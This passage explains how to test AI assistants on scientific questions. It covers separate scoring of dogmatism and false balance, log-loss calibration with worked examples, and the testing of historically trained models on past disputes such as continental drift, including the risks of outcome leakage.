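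The tester should report dogmatism and false balance separately. Suppose a test has 90 settled questions and 10 open ones. An assistant that sounds certain about everything would score 90 per cent, while one that calls everything debatable would score 10 per cent. Averaging the scores for the two kinds of question is fairer, but it gives both assistants 50 per cent. A developer still needs to know which failure each assistant has, because the remedy for one would make the other worse.

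The number of questions limits how precisely a test can measure an assistant's failure rate. If an assistant fails 10 of 100 settled questions, its true failure rate could easily be from about 5 to 17 per cent. Asking the same 100 questions ten times would show how much the answers vary, but would add little information about how the assistant answers other questions.

Developers should also repeat the test after changes that seem unrelated to science. Researchers at the University of Oxford retrained five models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals on medical advice, false information and conspiracy theories. The warmer versions made more errors, according to the university's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026).

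### Scoring stated confidence

On questions that later evidence settles, a tester can also score how confident the assistant was. A common method is *log loss*. If an assistant gives a claim a probability *p*, its loss is −ln *p* if the claim turns out true and −ln(1 − *p*) if it turns out false, so lower is better. If a share *q* of a large set of claims turns out true and the assistant gives them all the same probability, its average loss is

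$$L(p)=-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so the assistant does best by stating the confidence that the record justifies. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 per cent of a set of consensus claims later fail. Nobody knows the real rate, and it would differ between fields.

| Stated confidence in every claim | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.208 |
| 99% | 0.148 |
| 97% | 0.135 |
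| 90% | 0.171 |
| 50% | 0.693 |

The assistant that gives every claim a 50 per cent probability scores by far the worst, as it should, because this is extreme false balance. Slight overconfidence is penalised less, but the penalty grows without limit as confidence rises, and an assistant that was 100 per cent sure of a claim that failed would have an infinite loss.

A short test can easily miss the difference between 99 and 97 per cent. In a set of 100 claims, the assistant that says 99 per cent scores better than the one that says 97 if no more than one claim fails. If the true failure rate is 3 per cent and claims fail independently, this would happen about one time in five. With 1,000 claims, the assistant that says 99 per cent would score better about one time in a hundred.

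An assistant gains more by telling strong claims from weak ones than by lowering its confidence in all of them. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 claims come from well-tested fields, where 0.5 per cent fail, and 200 come from a weaker field, where 13 per cent fail. Overall, 3 per cent fail. An assistant that assigns 97 per cent confidence to every claim has a loss of 0.135, but one that assigns 99.5 per cent to the first group and 87 per cent to the second has a loss of 0.102. That improvement is more than twice what an assistant would gain by lowering its confidence in every claim from 99 to 97 per cent.

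Most answers don't state probabilities, so the tester has to get them another way. Asking the assistant for a number is easy, but it may say 80 per cent when asked and still write as if it were certain. A better check is to show the answer to ordinary readers and ask how likely they now think the claim is. If their estimates are well above the assistant's number, its wording is too strong.

Log loss can't score answers to a question that is still open, but the tester can compare the assistant's probability with estimates from a survey of specialists. In one such survey, specialists gave a natural origin of COVID-19 an average probability of 77 per cent. An assistant that said 99 per cent would need a very good reason. A small difference from the average would mean little, because the specialists' answers varied widely.

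### Testing models on past disputes

These methods show whether an assistant reports today's science well, but not whether it would have noticed that earlier experts were wrong, because its training text already includes the corrections. To test this, researchers could train a model only on text from before a chosen date and ask it about disputes that scientists resolved later.

Researchers could, for instance, ask a model trained on text up to 1930 to assess continental drift. The model would not yet have to conclude that continents move. They could then give it the later papers in order of publication and record how its confidence in drift changed. A good model would become much more confident when it reached the magnetic evidence of the 1950s and 1960s. If it became confident sooner than most geologists did, that would be evidence that its judgment could add something to theirs.

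The choice of disputes could decide the result. Suppose a test contains ten dissenters who were right and ten who were wrong. A contrarian model that gives every dissenter a 50 per cent chance of being right has an average log loss of 0.69, while a cautious model that gives each of them 5 per cent has a loss of 1.52. But if only one serious dissent in 20 succeeds, which is also a hypothetical rate, the contrarian model's loss on a representative set is still 0.69 and the cautious model's is 0.20. A test built from famous vindications like Wegener's would therefore favour the worse model. Researchers need to include Benveniste, Duesberg and many forgotten dissenters, for example by taking every paper that challenged a textbook claim in certain journals over a certain period.

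Knowledge of the outcome can also leak into the model. A library may date a scanned book by its first edition even though a later editor added an introduction, and a web page may keep its original date after years of changes. Training a model to hold a conversation can add later knowledge too, because the sample answers usually come from people who know what happened next or from models trained on later text. The question itself can give the answer away, since a modern researcher is more likely to ask about a theory that succeeded. Telling a current model to pretend that it is 1930 doesn't solve these problems.

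Researchers can look for leaks by asking the model about unrelated events after the cut-off date. They can also ask about the dispute without supplying the evidence. If the model favours continental drift just as strongly without the evidence from fossils and coastlines, it probably learned the answer in training. Removing famous names from the evidence would help show whether the model is responding to the argument or to the name "Wegener".

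Even in a clean test, the model would be weaker than a modern assistant, because far less text survives from before 1930 than developers use to train assistants today. We could therefore learn little about current assistants from its failure. The surviving text is also a biased sample, because libraries have tended to keep and scan what later readers thought important.

Testing models on future results avoids most of these problems. The Princeton team adds new Cochrane reviews to its test every month, which makes it less likely that a model has already seen the answers. Developers could go further and record the probabilities a model gives to each side of a live dispute before anyone knows the outcome. Clinical trials suit this well, because researchers register many of them in advance with a main outcome and an expected completion date. The developer can store the model's forecast alongside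 those of specialists and score both when the trial's results are released.
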